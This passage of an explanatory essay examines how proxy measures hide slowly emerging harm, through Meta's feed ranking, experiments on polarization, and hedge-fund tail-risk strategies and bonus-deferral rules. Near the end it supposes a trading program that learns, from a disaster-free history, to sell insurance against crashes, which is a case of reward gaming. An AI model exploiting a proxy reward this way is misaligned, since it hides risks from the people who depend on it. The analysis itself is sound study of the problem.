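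Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial is expensive and the possible penalty is enormous, so a large settlement is weak evidence of harm. The states argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a law scholar's analysis in DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* (2026).

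Under the settlement, teenagers get a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift, and the option of a feed not personalised by an algorithm. An independent auditor with broad access to Meta's information will report regularly and may take concerns to the attorneys general. The auditor will probably help more than the money in detecting harm, since outsiders would otherwise depend on leaks and lawsuits.

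A second Los Angeles trial, due to open on 4 November 2026, would have been the first in which Snap, the maker of Snapchat, faced a jury over such claims. It did not take place because Meta settled with the remaining plaintiff on 30 October and Snap settled on 2 November, according to *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next test trials are due to begin in March, according to *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026). The Straits Times notes that settling before a trial spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents private. Such settlements may help the plaintiffs while making it less likely that anyone else learns what the companies knew.

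### Three separate delays

The history of MSI is unusually well documented, so it is possible to estimate how long each stage took.

| Delay | What ended it | Months after the January 2018 launch |
|---|---|---|
| Until harm existed | Users rated their feeds as worse in surveys in summer 2018 | 7 at most |
| Until insiders knew | A researcher wrote the memo on outrage in November 2018 | 10 |
| Until the public knew | The *Wall Street Journal* published its investigation in September 2021 | 44 |

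The harm took at most a few months to appear, because publishers and parties needed time to see what worked and change their posts. Insiders took a few more months to recognise the pattern. Facebook's own researchers then described the problem in writing, but Facebook did not publish its findings, which accounts for the remaining 34 months, more than three-quarters of the total. Some outsiders had known all along, but each party or publisher could see only its own figures, and only Facebook heard from all of them.

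The detection lag ends when someone who can order a repair recognises the exploit. A data scientist who writes a memo can only propose a repair. If Zuckerberg was the person who could order it, the lag may have lasted until Stepanov's briefing in April 2020, 27 months after the launch, though he may well have known earlier. Once the lag ended, Facebook was still slow to make a broad repair because it did not want to lose engagement, and better detection would not have shortened that second delay.

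The length of the delay for Project Mercury depends on whether the study's result was valid. If it was, insiders knew by 2020 and the public learned of it more than five years later. If it was not, as Meta maintains, insiders learned nothing reliable from it and Meta had less to conceal. Stone also said that published studies had found the same effect. If so, people outside Meta could already have learned from those studies that users feel better after a break, but not that Meta had found this too.

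Even if Facebook had published everything in 2018, the largest question would have remained open. Its researchers knew that parties were posting more attacks, but not whether this made voters hate each other more. Finding out would have required experiments on feeds, which are slow and difficult even without secrecy.

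## Why the social effects of ranked feeds took years to measure

In 2018, Facebook could have tested whether its new ranking made voters dislike each other more by keeping a random group of users on the old ranking, moving another group to the new one, and surveying both a few months later. But the effect on any one person is probably small, and researchers can measure it only by asking people questions. Measurement is also difficult because nearly everyone uses the service, users influence each other, and the company that runs the feed holds the records.

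### The number of people an experiment needs

People answer a survey question differently for many reasons unrelated to feeds. The standard deviation, written σ, measures how much their answers vary. It is roughly how far a typical answer is from the average.

If a feed raised every user's hostility by 0.1 standard deviations, about 54 percent of users would be more hostile than the median person in a comparison group, instead of 50 percent. If it raised hostility by 0.01 standard deviations, the figure would be about 50.4 percent.

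To detect an effect of size δ, researchers compare the averages of two groups of *n* people. Chance alone makes the averages differ, typically by about √(2σ²/*n*), a quantity called the standard error. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of reporting an effect that does not exist, and want an 80 percent chance of finding one that does. Both conditions hold when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors, which gives:

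*n* = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.01 takes about 160,000. A platform records the clicks of that many people automatically, but persuading two groups of that size, or 320,000 people, to answer questions about politics is much harder.

### Leaving Facebook, and getting it for the first time

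To measure Facebook's effects on its users, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had randomly chosen users deactivate it for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Those users spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They reported greater well-being and became less politically polarized, but knew less about the news. They still used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

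Participants in such experiments know they have left Facebook, which is the weakness Meta saw in Project Mercury. The main sample was also unusual because it included only people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would give it up for a month for $102. And leaving alone is different from living in a community without Facebook, because a student who quits misses the parties her classmates still plan there.

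Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used Facebook's staged expansion across colleges to study whole communities. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges in stages before opening to the public in September 2006. Students needed a college email address to join, so they could not do so until their college gained access. Most then joined quickly. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges averaged 86 Facebook users for every 100 undergraduates.

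The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose College A gets Facebook in autumn 2004 and College B gets it a year later. Between spring 2004 and spring 2005, an index of poor mental health rises by 0.12 at A and by 0.03 at B. The rise at B is an estimate of how much the index would have risen at A without Facebook, so the estimated effect of Facebook is 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09.

This comparison is valid only if the two colleges would have changed in parallel without Facebook. This was uncertain because more selective colleges got Facebook earlier, and their students already had worse mental health. Braghieri and colleagues therefore checked whether trends differed before Facebook arrived. They also repeated the analysis with several other statistical methods, which did not change the main result.

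"Social Media and Mental Health" (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. That is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 percent, or 200 more students at a college of 10,000, few of whom could have known that Facebook was the reason.

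Small trials were unlikely to detect an effect of this size, which requires about 2,200 people per group. Four earlier randomised trials that Allcott and colleagues list had 63 to 263 participants and lasted from three minutes to a week. Even if split into two equal groups, the smallest could have reliably detected only effects of at least about 0.7 standard deviations, nearly twice the effect of losing a job.

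The college study has limits too. Students reported their own symptoms, and Facebook lacked many of its later features at the time. The study measured the effect of getting access to Facebook as a whole, so it provides little evidence about ranking.

The survey data ended in spring 2008, but the paper came out in 2022. The researchers used archived copies of Facebook's front page, which had listed the newest colleges, to find most of the dates when the site reached each college. The association that ran the survey then matched the dates to its responses and removed anything that could identify a college. The harm had appeared within a few semesters and most of the data had existed since 2008, so the fourteen-year delay came from the work of combining scattered records, or from nobody attempting it.

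### Experiments on the feed itself

Researchers have to compare feeds to isolate the effect of ranking. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users over about two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranker would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. Because each person rated both feeds, differences between people did not add noise to the comparison, and 806 participants were enough.

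In the audit, the tweets the ranker chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). Readers felt worse about those opponents after reading them (0.17), and they did not prefer the political tweets the ranker chose. Researchers can therefore show within weeks that engagement is a poor proxy for what users say they want. But participants reported their feelings tweet by tweet, so researchers cannot tell from the audit whether a worse opinion of opponents lasts until the evening, let alone until an election.

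Measuring a ranked feed's effect on lasting attitudes requires an experiment that changes people's real feeds. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several such experiments on Facebook and Instagram. They replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, or showed people less from politically like-minded sources. The first results came out in 2023. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, removing reshares or reducing like-minded sources did not make people's attitudes less polarized. The chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

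Other researchers have found ways to work without a platform's permission. Piccardi and colleagues describe one in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. Their browser extension intercepts each batch of 35 posts that X, formerly Twitter, sends to a user's "For You" feed. A classifier picks out the political posts, and a server changes their order before the user sees them.

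*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds. The outcome was affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people rate their own party than the other on a scale from 0 to 100. Within ten days the reranking had changed this gap by 2.1 points, widening it when the posts moved up and narrowing it when they moved down.

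In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. The first moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up, and the second also moved insults and outrage down. The third added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that supporters of both parties would value, and the fifth replaced them with ones that contradicted stereotypes about the parties.

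Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in warmth by 1.5 points. The gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so this would undo about two and a half years of growth.

By the sample-size rule, detecting an effect of 0.027 takes about 22,000 people per group, more than twice the study's total number of participants. Stray and colleagues reduced the requirement by comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones. If the two sets of answers were correlated at 0.9, for example, the changes would have a fifth of the variance of the answers, and the study would need a fifth as many people. But only 3,739 people answered the last survey, so the effect is near the limit of what the study could detect, and the exact figure deserves little weight.

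The researchers had planned to examine ten outcomes. If the new rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive. But polarization fell under all five alternatives, although three of the declines were too small to distinguish from chance. The average decline resembles Piccardi's result. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for political opponents or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

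The alternative rankings reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. If time is the reward, then by the earlier test for telling exploits from side effects, the polarization on Facebook looks like a small exploit, because changing the ranking would slightly reduce active time. On X it looks like a side effect that the company could remove without losing active time. These figures cover only desktop use, because the extension could not reach phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling.

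### Switching the ranking on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of these feeds for about seven weeks. Depending on which feed they had been using, some people switched the ranking on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the same feed. The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points.

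| Outcome | Ranking switched on (1,206 people) | Ranking switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

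Switching the ranked feed on had statistically significant effects on every outcome except affective polarization, while switching it off had no significant effects. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only about half the participants.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because ranking changes whom people follow. The ranked feed promoted posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Those activists' posts would still appear in a chronological feed, so switching the ranking off does not undo its earlier influence. If Facebook's ranking worked the same way, it might have shaped users' opinions years before 2020, and turning it off for an election would not have revealed that effect.

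The data support part of this explanation. Switching on the ranked feed shifted a combined index of policy views by 0.12 standard deviations. The switch-off experiment had more than 1,800 people per group, enough to detect an effect of that size in the other direction. The switch-on experiment had only about 600 per group, and small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently to political posts than other users do. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but could not adjust for personality.

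An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms suggests that a recommender can also keep the effects of a temporary change. In spring 2022 the platform ran a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most under thirty seconds, telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. It stopped for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed.

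In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 users targeted by a campaign meant to get them to go to bed with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the targeted users' late-night use was 14.75 percent higher than the others', and their total use was 2.18 percent higher. Eight weeks later, their late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher, but their total use was no longer higher.

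Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender new evidence about users' tastes. Before it, the system rarely showed some users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that they liked them. The campaign's clips supplied that evidence, and the system recommended different videos after the campaign ended. Videos about games, anime and sports took up a larger share of the feed, and videos about books a smaller one. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

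This explanation fits the lasting change in recommendations, but the effect is surprisingly large. Only 18 percent of treated users received a clip, compared with 2 percent of the others. If the clips caused the whole increase, one clip nearly doubled late-night use among people who saw one only because of the campaign. The researchers could not fully rule out that the celebrities made viewers like the platform more.

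The experiment also shows the advantage of having a platform's records. The increase in total use was only 0.02 standard deviations, which, by the rule, takes about 40,000 people per group to detect. Gauthier and colleagues, working without X's help, had to rely on self-reports for most participants to know whether they had stayed on their assigned feed.

### Whether a few months can stand in for years

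The 2020 experiments seriously challenge the idea that ranked feeds drive political hostility. If ranking had large and immediate effects on attitudes, removing it during an election should have revealed them.

Short experiments would be a good guide to years of use if people's attitudes soon settled at a new level. Stray and colleagues think their six-month experiment probably captured the lasting effect, because they cite industry experience that users adjust to a new ranking in about three months. Piccardi's results fit this view. Ten days of a changed feed moved the gap in warmth by 2.1 points in Piccardi's experiment, and six months moved it by 1.5 in Stray's. If hostility kept building up, the longer experiment would probably have shown a larger effect. However, the two experiments changed feeds in different ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

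The social effects of ranked feeds may build up too slowly for an experiment to detect. Suppose a ranked feed steadily raises hostility by a total of 0.3 standard deviations over ten years. In three months it would add 0.0075 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 280,000 people per group. An experiment with 10,000 per group would probably find nothing, even though the ten-year effect is more than three times as large as the effect of Facebook's arrival on students' mental health.

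Some evidence suggests that the effects build up over time. In the college study, the harm to mental health grew for up to two and a half years after Facebook arrived. But mental health may respond differently from political opinion, and the sleep campaign's effects faded instead of growing. Gauthier and colleagues add that party loyalty and affective polarization may be too rigid to change in a few weeks, while views on current events shift more easily. A short experiment that measures only polarization could therefore miss a change in opinion.

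Even an accurate finding of no effect would apply only to changing one person's feed while everyone else's stays the same. Suppose a ranking makes each user 1 point more hostile directly, and another 2 points more hostile because politicians write angrier posts to suit it and friends share them. An experiment that gives one user in a thousand a gentler feed doesn't change what the politicians and friends post, so it measures only 1 of the 3 points. Stray and colleagues expect that changing the ranking for everyone would reduce polarization by more than their experiment did. This is plausible, given what publishers and parties told Facebook, but their experiment could not test it. A holdout of users scattered across the platform would have the same problem, however long it lasted.

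A platform could capture more of these indirect effects by changing the ranking for whole towns, much as Facebook's expansion reached whole colleges, although national politicians would still write for the ranking that most voters had. People in the same town tend to resemble each other, so each additional person there adds less information. If researchers surveyed 500 people per town, and differences between towns accounted for 1 percent of the variance in answers, they would need about six times as many people (1 + 499 × 0.01) as they would if they changed the ranking person by person. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 9,600 people per group, spread over 20 towns. Detecting an effect of 0.01 would take almost a million people per group in about 1,900 towns, which only the company that runs the feed could arrange.

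## Harm that is rare and large: trading judged over short periods

A loss that wipes out an investment fund is easy to see, unlike a feed's effect on each user, which may be too small to measure. But the loss may take twenty years to happen, and until then a trader who runs a small chance of ruin every year can show almost nothing but profits.

A company that insures houses against earthquakes collects premiums every year and pays out in very few of them. If it charged too little and kept no reserves, its accounts would still look excellent until an earthquake struck. A trader can sell similar protection against a fall in share prices, which also carries a small chance of a very large loss, known as tail risk.

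### A strategy that wins in most years

Suppose a fund manager's strategy beats its benchmark, the standard that investors compare it with, by 5 points in 95 percent of years, and loses everything in the rest. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benchmark pays nothing, so that a total loss leaves the fund 100 points behind. The expected result is:

0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25 points a year

On average, the strategy is slightly worse than doing nothing. But a manager who uses it has a 0.95^5, or 0.77, chance of a perfect record after five years and a 0.60 chance after ten. The average wait for the disaster is 20 years, so many managers would retire before it happened.

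Judged by annual return, the strategy scores +5. Investors know that a high return can come from luck or recklessness, so they often use the Sharpe ratio, which divides a fund's average return above that of a safe investment by the standard deviation of its returns. Suppose the strategy's returns in good years average 5 points with a standard deviation of 2.5. A record without the disaster has a Sharpe ratio of 2, while a competent manager who averages 3 points with a standard deviation of 3 has a ratio of 1. With the disaster included, the strategy's true ratio is about −0.01, but the disaster is not in the record.

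Additional clean years are only weak evidence of skill. Suppose half of the managers with such records are skilled and run no risk of disaster, and the other half use the strategy. The chance that a given manager is skilled rises from 50 percent to 56 percent after five clean years and to 63 percent after ten. An investor would need to see 58 clean years to be 95 percent sure.

In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001), the finance professor Andrew Lo calculated how much data an investor would need to estimate the probability of a rare event directly. If the true probability is 5 percent a year, estimating it with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² = 475 years of data. Even that would not settle whether the strategy here is worth using, because it breaks even at a 4.8 percent chance of disaster (5 ÷ 105), which is well within 1 percentage point of 5 percent.

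Another common measure, Value-at-Risk, estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a set period at a chosen level of confidence, often 95 percent. A yearly figure at that level would miss a disaster with a 4 percent chance of happening each year, because that chance is below the 5 percent cutoff. Lo also pointed out that Value-at-Risk averages over very different conditions. A fund might report a figure of $10 million when its Value-at-Risk is $100 million if share prices fall by 5 percent or more and $1 million otherwise.

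By the earlier test, the strategy is an exploit, not a side effect, because a manager who gave up the risk would also give up the 5 points.

### Capital Decimation Partners

To show how good such a record can look, Lo invented a hedge fund (a lightly regulated fund for wealthy investors and institutions) called Capital Decimation Partners and applied one simple strategy to actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999.

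| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|
| Total return over eight years | 2,721% | 367% |
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

The fund sold put options on the S&P 500. The seller of such an option receives a premium and promises to pay the difference if the index is below an agreed level, the strike, on a given date. Every month the fund sold options that expired within three months and had a strike about 7 percent below the index.

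In its first trade, on 20 December 1991, the fund sold 2,300 put option contracts with a strike of 360 for $4.625 per unit of the index, which stood at 387. Four weeks later the index had risen to 419 and the options cost $1.125, so the fund had gained $805,000, or 8.1 percent of its initial $10 million. If the index had instead finished at about 312 in March, 19 percent below where it began, this trade alone would have lost the entire $10 million. The S&P 500 fell by 20 percent in a single day in October 1987, just over four years before Lo's record starts.

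During those eight years, the fund lost almost a third of its value in August and September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. It then gained 27 percent in October and 23 percent in November, and finished the year up 87 percent. An investor could easily have taken this recovery as proof that the fund could survive a crisis.

Lo called selling options of this kind a well-known trick of unscrupulous managers, and wrote that most sophisticated investors can spot a fund that simply does this. An investor who demands a full list of positions will see the options. So he invented a second fund that never sells options. It reproduces the gains and losses from selling a put option by buying shares when the price falls and selling them when it rises. In one week the share price fell from $40.25 to $36.50, and the fund raised its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013.

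The list of positions looks like that of a manager who buys bargains. But if the price kept falling, the fund would keep buying with borrowed money. Lo asked readers to imagine similar reports for 500 different shares, where the investor would have every position and still not know the risk.

Spreading money among several managers may not help either. Lo modelled funds whose returns are unrelated in normal times but which all respond to a rare shock. If the shock has a probability of 0.001 and ten times the variance of each fund's own fluctuations, the correlation between two funds over all periods together is below 0.01, so they look independent. During the shock, the correlation is about 0.9.

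Selling protection is a legitimate business. Lo noted that insurers who cover catastrophes take this kind of risk knowingly and set aside capital for it. The invented funds are harmful because their investors would think they were paying for skill.

### What the manager earns meanwhile

Suppose the fund holds $100 million, the manager takes 20 percent of any profit, and the investors withdraw the rest each year to keep the fund the same size.

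| | Manager | Investors |
|---|---|---|
| A good year | +$1 million | +$4 million |
| The disaster | 0 | −$100 million |
| Expected, first year | +$0.95 million | −$1.2 million |
| Expected, over ten years | +$7.6 million | −$9.6 million |

About $2 million of the investors' expected ten-year loss comes from the bad strategy, and the other $7.6 million comes from the fee. The manager has a three-in-five chance of collecting the full $10 million and, if the fund fails, keeps the fees already paid.

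Many hedge funds charge "2 and 20", a yearly fee of 2 percent of the money invested plus 20 percent of profits. The finance blog Calculated Risk (2013) reproduced a cynical recipe in which managers on these terms borrow as much as possible, make risky investments with high returns, and walk away rich when the fund goes bust.

The yearly fee can also make a manager more careful, because a fund that fails stops paying it. *The economics of hedge funds* models a manager who reduces borrowing after poor results to keep the fund alive, even though the manager is indifferent to risk. In its calibration, most of a manager's pay comes from the yearly fee. In the example fund, if one investor group in ten leaves each year for unrelated reasons, a manager who matches the benchmark can expect about $20 million in total from the 2 percent fee. A manager who uses the risky strategy can expect only slightly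 more, $20.3 million from both fees.

But investors have little reason to pay 2 percent for a fund that only matches its benchmark. If one group in five left such a manager each year, the manager's expected fees would be $10 million, and the risky strategy would pay twice as much. So the temptation comes largely from competition with managers who appear to do better.

In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, gave central bankers a warning in which competition was central. *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005) contrasted investment managers with the bankers of an earlier, more regulated period. Those bankers were extremely conservative because their salaries had little upside and depositors might rush to withdraw if they seemed incompetent. Depositors' money was safe, though Rajan also called the old system very inefficient.

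An investment manager's pay rises a lot after good results and falls much less after bad ones, and managers are anxious to keep up with their peers. According to an outline of the argument published by the IMF (2015), this has two worrying results. Managers take concealed tail risk, the risk of rare but large losses, which lets them appear to outperform their peers most of the time. They also herd, since a manager who makes the same investments as everyone else will not look worse than them. Each behaviour makes the other worse, and Rajan warned that institutions' collective behaviour could make the rare losses more likely.

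He was right to worry, at least about banks. UK regulators later said that one cause of the 2008 financial crisis was pay that rewarded excessive risk-taking.

### Two funds that failed

In November 2010 the bank Credit Suisse issued XIV, an exchange-traded note, which is a debt security that people can buy and sell like a share. Each day XIV moved by the opposite percentage to a set of futures contracts on the VIX, an index of how much fluctuation option traders expect in US share prices. Buyers of those futures usually pay extra for protection against turmoil, so holders of XIV were in effect selling insurance. The note nearly tripled in value in 2017.

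On 5 February 2018 US share prices fell by about 4 percent, a large fall for one day but not a crash. VIX futures almost doubled, and XIV, in which investors had held about $1.9 billion, lost about 96 percent of its value. Credit Suisse closed the note later that month. Part of the jump in futures prices probably came from the products themselves, a collective effect of the kind Rajan had described. After a loss, issuers of such products had to buy futures late in the day to keep their exposure in line, which pushed the price up further.

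XIV took more than seven years to fail, but its prospectus stated that its expected long-term value was zero. A reader could have learned on the first day that the note would probably fail, but not when. Its failure is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a long run of gains than of secrecy.

Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund founded in 1994, borrowed heavily to bet that small gaps between the prices of similar securities would close. It returned more than 40 percent after fees in both 1995 and 1996. In 1998, in the same turmoil that hurt Lo's invented fund, it lost more than $4 billion in a few months. That September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together a group of banks, and 14 of them put in $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

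The fund's partners seem to have underestimated the risk. They had much of their own wealth in the fund and lost most of that, so they were evidently not just collecting fees on a strategy they expected to fail. Few outsiders were in a position to correct them. *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management* explains that US law exempts hedge funds from the rules for ordinary investment companies if they have fewer than 100 investors or accept only very wealthy investors and large institutions. This fund did have to register with the futures trading regulator.

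### Better measures, and why better fees are harder

Investors may need a better measure than the Sharpe ratio, since it can be gamed. In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) started from the premise that agents have a reason to game proxies. They found that gaming substantially affects popular measures even when trading is expensive, and they worked out the conditions under which a measure cannot be gamed. In the version published in 2007, the measure that meets these conditions resembles the average of a power utility function over the fund's history. Such a function gives a large loss far more weight than a gain of the same size.

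With a typical setting for how much investors dislike risk, and *r* standing for each year's return above the safe rate, the measure is:

Score = −½ × ln(average of 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)²)

A fund that gained 5 percent in each of 19 years and lost 50 percent in one has an average return of 2.25 percent and a Sharpe ratio of 0.19, so by both measures it looks better than a safe investment. The new measure gives it about −3 percent. A total loss in any year would give it a score of minus infinity, whatever its returns in the other years.

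"Manipulation-proof" means that managers with no special knowledge of the market cannot expect to raise their score by rearranging their bets. The score still cannot detect a loss that has yet to happen. After five years without a disaster, the strategy in the worked example scores 4.9 percent, the same as a skilled manager who beats the benchmark by 5 points a year. The measure is useful for comparing long records that contain some disasters, but much less useful for deciding whom to trust after five good years.

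Paying managers is harder than scoring them. A score can fall to minus infinity, but a manager can't pay back more than he has. In *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), the statisticians' and economists' version of the problem is a "performance-mimicking" argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. A skilled manager reliably turns $100 into $105 in a year.
2. An unskilled manager places a fair bet that turns $100 into $105 with probability 100 ÷ 105, or 95.2 percent, and loses everything otherwise. The market for options lets people construct bets of this kind.
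3. In 95.2 percent of years the two have identical returns, so any fee based on returns must pay them the same.
4. The unskilled manager therefore expects to earn 95.2 percent of the skilled manager's fee in the first year, and 61 percent of it in the tenth.

The strategy in the worked example is almost the same bet at slightly worse odds. The argument also covers larger gains. For example, a manager with no skill has a one-half chance of matching a manager who doubles investors' money.

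*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. Postponing bonuses or taking them back does not solve this unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies. In another summary of the work, Foster and Young add that unskilled managers can capture a substantial share of the fees even if they pay outright penalties for poor results.

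In the example fund, the manager expects to gain 0.95 × $1 million from good years, so the penalty for a disaster would have to be at least $19 million to remove the temptation. Few managers could pay that. Making them invest their own money in the fund has a similar effect in theory, but Foster and Young argue that the derivatives market keeps this from being a complete remedy. For example, a manager might privately buy protection against the fund's collapse.

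### Deferred bonuses and clawback

Since the 2008 crisis, regulators have mostly tried to lengthen the evaluation window. A bank that defers a bonus pays part of it several years later and can cancel the unpaid part if trouble appears in the meantime. UK rules call this cancellation malus. Clawback goes further and requires the employee to return money already received.

Suppose the fund in the example holds all of the manager's performance fees until the end of the fifth year and cancels them if the disaster happens first. The manager's expected fees over the five years fall from $4.3 million to $3.9 million, or by 10 percent. Holding the fees for ten years would cut the expected fees for that period by 21 percent. Deferral takes away the fees only if the disaster happens before they are paid, and most of these disasters happen later.

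The UK has tried delaying bankers' pay for longer than most countries. *Remuneration reform* (2024), a consultation by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, recounts the history. The first rules required a delay of at least three years. A parliamentary commission then argued that bank problems can take much longer to surface, and recommended deferring a substantial part of pay for up to ten years. In June 2015 the PRA set a minimum of seven years for the most senior managers, five for risk managers and three to five for other staff who take significant risks. It chose the longer periods partly because they were closer to the length of a business cycle.

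The same consultation cites a 2022 Bank of England working paper by Sakalauskaite and Harris, which indicates that longer deferral may have led banks to pay the affected people more in total, and more of it as fixed salary. Fixed salary is not at risk if things go wrong, so this partly defeats the purpose of these rules. The PRA also looked at cases in which banks had cancelled some employees' bonuses, and in 80 percent of them no senior manager lost anything.

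The regulators' own reviews concluded that the rules were well established at banks and largely working as intended. This is evidence that banks follow the rules, but much weaker evidence that traders take fewer hidden risks, because nobody can observe those risks directly and they might not cause losses for decades. Firms also had grounds to complain, because bankers who must wait seven years for their money can move to a country or an industry where they don't have to wait.

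The regulators loosened the rules in October 2025. PRA's *Remuneration Reform* (2025) sets a single minimum deferral period of four years for everyone the rules cover, including senior managers, for whom the original proposal was five. Deferred payments to senior managers can now begin in the first year instead of the third. Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) describes the cut for senior managers as eight years to four, because they had also had to hold shares for up to a year after the seven-year deferral.

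Banks now defer 40 percent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60 percent of anything above that. On a £1 million bonus, they defer £468,000, compared with £600,000 under the old rules. Banks may also apply the shorter deferral periods to bonuses awarded in earlier years but not yet paid.

The PRA analysed how long adverse outcomes took to come to light after the decisions that caused them. In recent years, 70 percent were discovered within four years and less than half within three, which was a good reason to reject the three-year period that some firms wanted. The other 30 percent surface after the bonuses have been paid. The true share may be higher, because the analysis, like the public list of reward hacks, omits whatever nobody has found yet. The regulators responded that banks should freeze payments during an investigation, can reduce an employee's later bonuses, and may choose longer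 periods.

A four-year deferral might be reasonable for misconduct and bad loans, but it's a poor match for tail risk. The strategy in the example has an 81 percent chance of surviving four years. If a bank defers 40 percent of a bonus, pays it in four equal yearly parts and cancels what remains after a disaster, the trader's expected bonus falls by only about 5 percent. Successful clawback would make that reduction larger, but the bank would have to recover money that a former employee may have spent.

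Hedge funds may soon have looser pay rules than banks. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Remuneration* (2026) proposes to drop fixed deferral periods for fund managers and let their boards decide whether to defer pay and for how long. Firms could still use malus and clawback but would no longer have to. The FCA, which supervises fund managers, argues that rules written for banks do not suit these firms, whose investors have different time horizons. It has asked for views on keeping a minimum deferral period for larger firms and expects to publish final rules in early 2027.

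The FCA is right that a single period makes little sense for funds as different as these. But Lo's invented fund was a hedge fund, and boards that choose their own deferral periods have the same records in front of them as the investors do. (Delaying the reward of an AI system in training raises different problems.)

### Looking at the strategy instead of the record

A trading program that learns by trial and error from past prices could pick up the same strategy with no intent to deceive anyone. Suppose its developers train it on ten years of history and reward it for each year's profit. If the chance of disaster is 5 percent a year, there is a 60 percent chance that the history contains none. Selling insurance would then have earned 5 points every year, and the program will learn to do it. Replaying the history a million times gives the program more practice but doesn't add any disasters.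 If the history contains one disaster, the strategy averages −5.5 points a year and the program will learn to avoid it.

A longer record would take centuries to collect, so investors and developers need to examine the strategy itself. For the first of Lo's invented funds, an investor only needs to ask how much the fund would lose if the index fell by 20 percent this month. The manager could have answered that on the first day. For the second fund, a list of its shares isn't enough, and the investor would also have to ask what the manager does when prices keep falling.

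Limits on trading can also help. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* argues that they are essential, because without them a manager can undo the incentives in a performance fee. A ban on selling options would stop Lo's first fund but not the second, which never sold any. A limit on borrowing would restrict both.

Human managers may refuse to describe their strategies, saying that competitors would copy them, and they may not know what they would do in a crash. A program is easier to test. Before it makes any real trades, its developers can run it on invented prices in which shares fall by 30 percent in a week and watch what it does, without needing to know how it chooses its trades. But they can only test it on crashes they think of. Someone who tested a program like XIV in 2017 against a 4 percent fall in share prices would also have needed to guess that VIX futures could almost double on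 the same day.

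## Harm that follows from the user's later choices: advice rated on the spot

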